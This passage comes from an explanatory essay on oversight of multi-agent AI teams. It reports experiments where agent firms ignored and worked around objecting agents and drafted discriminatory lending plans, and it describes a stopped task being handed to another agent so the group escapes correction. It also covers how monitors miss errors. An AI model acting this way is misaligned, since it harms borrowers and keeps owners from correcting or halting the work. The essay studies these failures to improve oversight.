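Single agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about 22% of Opus 4.1's ethics gap on the business plans. People who rated 74 of the plans without knowing which kind of system wrote them also scored the firms lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. That gap of 0.34 points is somewhat smaller than the 0.43 points the model grader found.

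Dividing the work caused part of the problem. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering whether the whole plan was ethical. Some agents with broader roles did object, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. A single agent working alone for the bank refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested fairer products. One multi-agent firm proposed targeting areas with household incomes below $45,000. Some of its agents objected, but this led only to a plan to document business reasons for the strategy in case regulators asked.

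This matters for oversight because a single agent's refusal alerts the client, who then has to decide whether to drop the idea or look elsewhere. If the firm works around an agent that refuses, the client may never learn that any agent objected. Reviewers didn't solve this problem in the software teams, where they tended to run existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

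The results don't show that firms of agents are generally better at business. On the news task, false stories attracted more views, so a program could gain on the business measure by doing worse on ethics. The size of the gap also depends on the model. Moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 removed most of it on two kinds of task but none of it on the third. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for the two GPT models they tested. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to format their emails correctly. The experiment is evidence that a team can behave worse than its members, but because all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, it is weaker evidence of how often today's teams do.

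### Authority and trust along a chain

One response, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev et al.) proposes, is to set rules for how work passes from one agent to the next. Suppose the shop's owner gives the discount release to a lead agent, which hires an outside payments agent, which in turn hires a tax agent.

Under the proposal, each agent would pass on only the authority the next task needs. For example, the tax agent could read the shop's tax settings but not change its prices, and its access to anything sensitive would end with the task. Software would withdraw permissions if an agent's record suddenly worsened. Actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money, would need explicit confirmation.

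Each agent is responsible to whoever hired it for all of the work it was hired to do, including any part it delegates. The payments agent, for example, can't excuse a wrong tax calculation to the lead agent by blaming the tax agent. In a long chain, the owner can't reasonably audit every subcontractor, so Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the owner to renew its authority.

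The lead agent has no contract with the tax agent and may be unable to watch it directly, so the payments agent checks the tax agent's work and signs a report. The lead agent relies on outside certification that the payments agent checks properly. How closely an agent is checked depends on how much it is trusted. An agent with a poor record might have a spending cap and compulsory oversight, while one with a good record could work more freely. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents could improve their records by accepting only easy jobs.

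The proposal also calls for agents to question ambiguous requests. If an agent carries out every instruction that breaks no explicit rule, it can pass a small misunderstanding down the whole chain. But if agents refer every doubt to a person, approval fatigue returns, so the proposal reserves most interruptions for uncertain or critical decisions.

The proposal's most demanding rule is that nobody should delegate a task without a way to verify the result. If a task is too vague to verify, the delegating agent must keep splitting it until each piece can pass a definite check. This works well for mathematics, but the web page and the payment service can both pass their own tests and still produce the £81 error. Splitting the release further would create more boundaries where the parts could be incompatible.

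The framework is a design that nobody seems to have tested as a whole. Experiments on some of its parts have had mixed results. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, binding contracts increased cooperation far more than reputation did, which suggests that the proposal's contracts would help more than its reputation scores. Liability also has little effect on an agent that owns nothing. Tomašev and colleagues would make agents post a bond before starting work, but the people or companies behind the agents would have to provide the money. A signed report proves who made a claim, but not that it is true. A useful trial would plant errors at the bottom of chains of different lengths and count how many reached the owner, with and without the rules.

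### Who answers for a joint result?

Suppose the bank adopts the firm's lending plan and a regulator finds it discriminatory. The agent that projected revenue calculated correctly, the one that studied customers reported accurately, and the one that wrote the plan combined what it had received. Each agent followed its instructions, so a log of their actions might not contain a mistake by any one of them.

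The bank is the natural party to hold responsible, because it chose the goal and used the plan. But inside the bank, the blame may fall on whoever clicked "approve". Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which a company includes a person mainly to absorb liability for results she can't control. An employee with 19 seconds per request is in that position. It would be fairer to blame the executive who decided how many agents the employee had to supervise.

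When the agents belong to different owners, there may be nobody to blame. Rival sellers' pricing agents, for example, can keep prices high without any agreement. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that aligning each agent is not enough, partly because well-behaved agents can lose out to those that ignore the rules. It calls for putting as much effort into the conditions under which agents interact as into aligning each one. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) asks whether a person harmed by the combined result of many agents' actions can reach anyone with the power to correct it. Baronchelli expects that a few platforms will control their own agents tightly and that no one will be able to settle disputes between platforms.

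Stopping a group can also be harder than stopping its members. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept correction can form a group that does not. In an invented example, the shop's owner tells the payments agent to stop, and it does, but the lead agent then gives the unfinished task to another agent. Shen and colleagues' firms similarly worked around agents that refused. The owner's order therefore has to apply to the whole project. Even then, it may come too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency switches and rollbacks may not help once an agent has done something irreversible.

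### Limit the team or monitor it?

Davenport wants governments to outlaw large swarms of agents. He argues that agents need a human in the loop to behave well, and that a person can follow only a small group, perhaps fewer than ten. He thinks no human or group of humans could keep track of more than that, and that the potential for mischief grows with the number of agents. He doesn't want to rely on agents to watch each other, because even the Google DeepMind researchers who favour this admit they don't yet know how to make it work.

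A numerical limit on agents would be easy to understand, and a regulator could enforce it without judging how risky each project is. But Davenport offers no measurement to support the figure of ten, and the span-of-control formula suggests that the right number depends on how often agents need help and how long their work takes to check. A thousand agents proving lemmas in isolation may need less human attention than three with access to a bank account. A limit of ten would have ruled out both Fermat formalisations, yet a company could evade it by running fewer agents for longer. The limit might not have covered OpenAI's 1,200 agents, because they were not supposed to be a team. Limiting how many agents can reach the same outside systems would address the problem more directly.

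The 1,000-agent Fermat run relied on several layers of automated protection instead. Martin and colleagues explain that each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access. One program checked commands and file changes before they took effect, and another reviewed the team's actions separately. Isolation limits the harm from an action that both programs miss, even when no one is paying attention.

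This approach suits mathematics because the agents did not need to contact the outside world. An AI café manager has to email suppliers and spend money, so its owner can limit its outside access but not remove it. Someone also has to handle the monitors' alarms. If each of 1,000 agents took 500 actions over 28.7 hours and the monitors wrongly flagged one action in a thousand, a person would face 500 false alarms, or about one every three and a half minutes. More automation could sort these alarms, but monitors that run on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots, which is why Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family.

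Companies can combine the two approaches by letting a team of agents grow only to a size at which monitoring has proved reliable on similar work. For a team that handles money or personal data, that limit might still be fewer than ten agents.

### If the lag closes quickly

In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026), who teaches managers, writes that he had expected people to spend some time working out how to organise and direct agents. By October he had concluded that organising work was "just one more thing AI can learn to do". If he is right, many of the points at which people now see the work will disappear without anyone deciding to reduce oversight, because companies created those points to get the work done rather than to oversee it.

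| Human checkpoint | Why companies have it now | If AI manages well |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing and assigning the work | Agents often divide it badly | Disappears by default |
| Following progress and settling disputes | Agents miss conflicts or can't resolve them | Disappears by default |
| Combining and testing the parts | The parts often don't fit | Disappears by default |
| Choosing the goal | Only the owner knows what she wants | Remains, perhaps as one short instruction |
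| Approving irreversible actions | Mistakes are expensive | Needs a rule |
| Granting more access or adding agents | Companies control costs and security | Needs a rule |
| Hearing agents' objections | A human manager reads their reports | Needs a rule |

Companies have a reason to drop even the checks in the last three rows. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, including two days of human review. If a rule preserves the review and agents do the rest 30 times as fast, the project takes 5.3 days. A competitor without the rule finishes in 3.3 days. The two extra days are few compared with the 95 that automation saves, but a company racing a rival may still consider them too many. A rule that binds every competitor would remove this disadvantage.

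The rule would also have to specify what the reviewer does, since a tired person could meet a requirement for human involvement by approving actions without checking them. The *Singapore Consensus* lists more useful forms of review, such as checking a plan before agents carry it out, changing a proposed action and redirecting agents partway through a task. Reviewers would also need practice. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people work that agents could do, so that they keep the skill to judge it. An AI manager focused on efficiency would not do this on its own, because it slows each project slightly.

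Such rules are easier to write while people still manage the work. The shop could record which errors its managers catch, and whether they catch them in the plan, the progress reports or when they combine the parts. Without that record, it would have to guess which of their checks to keep.
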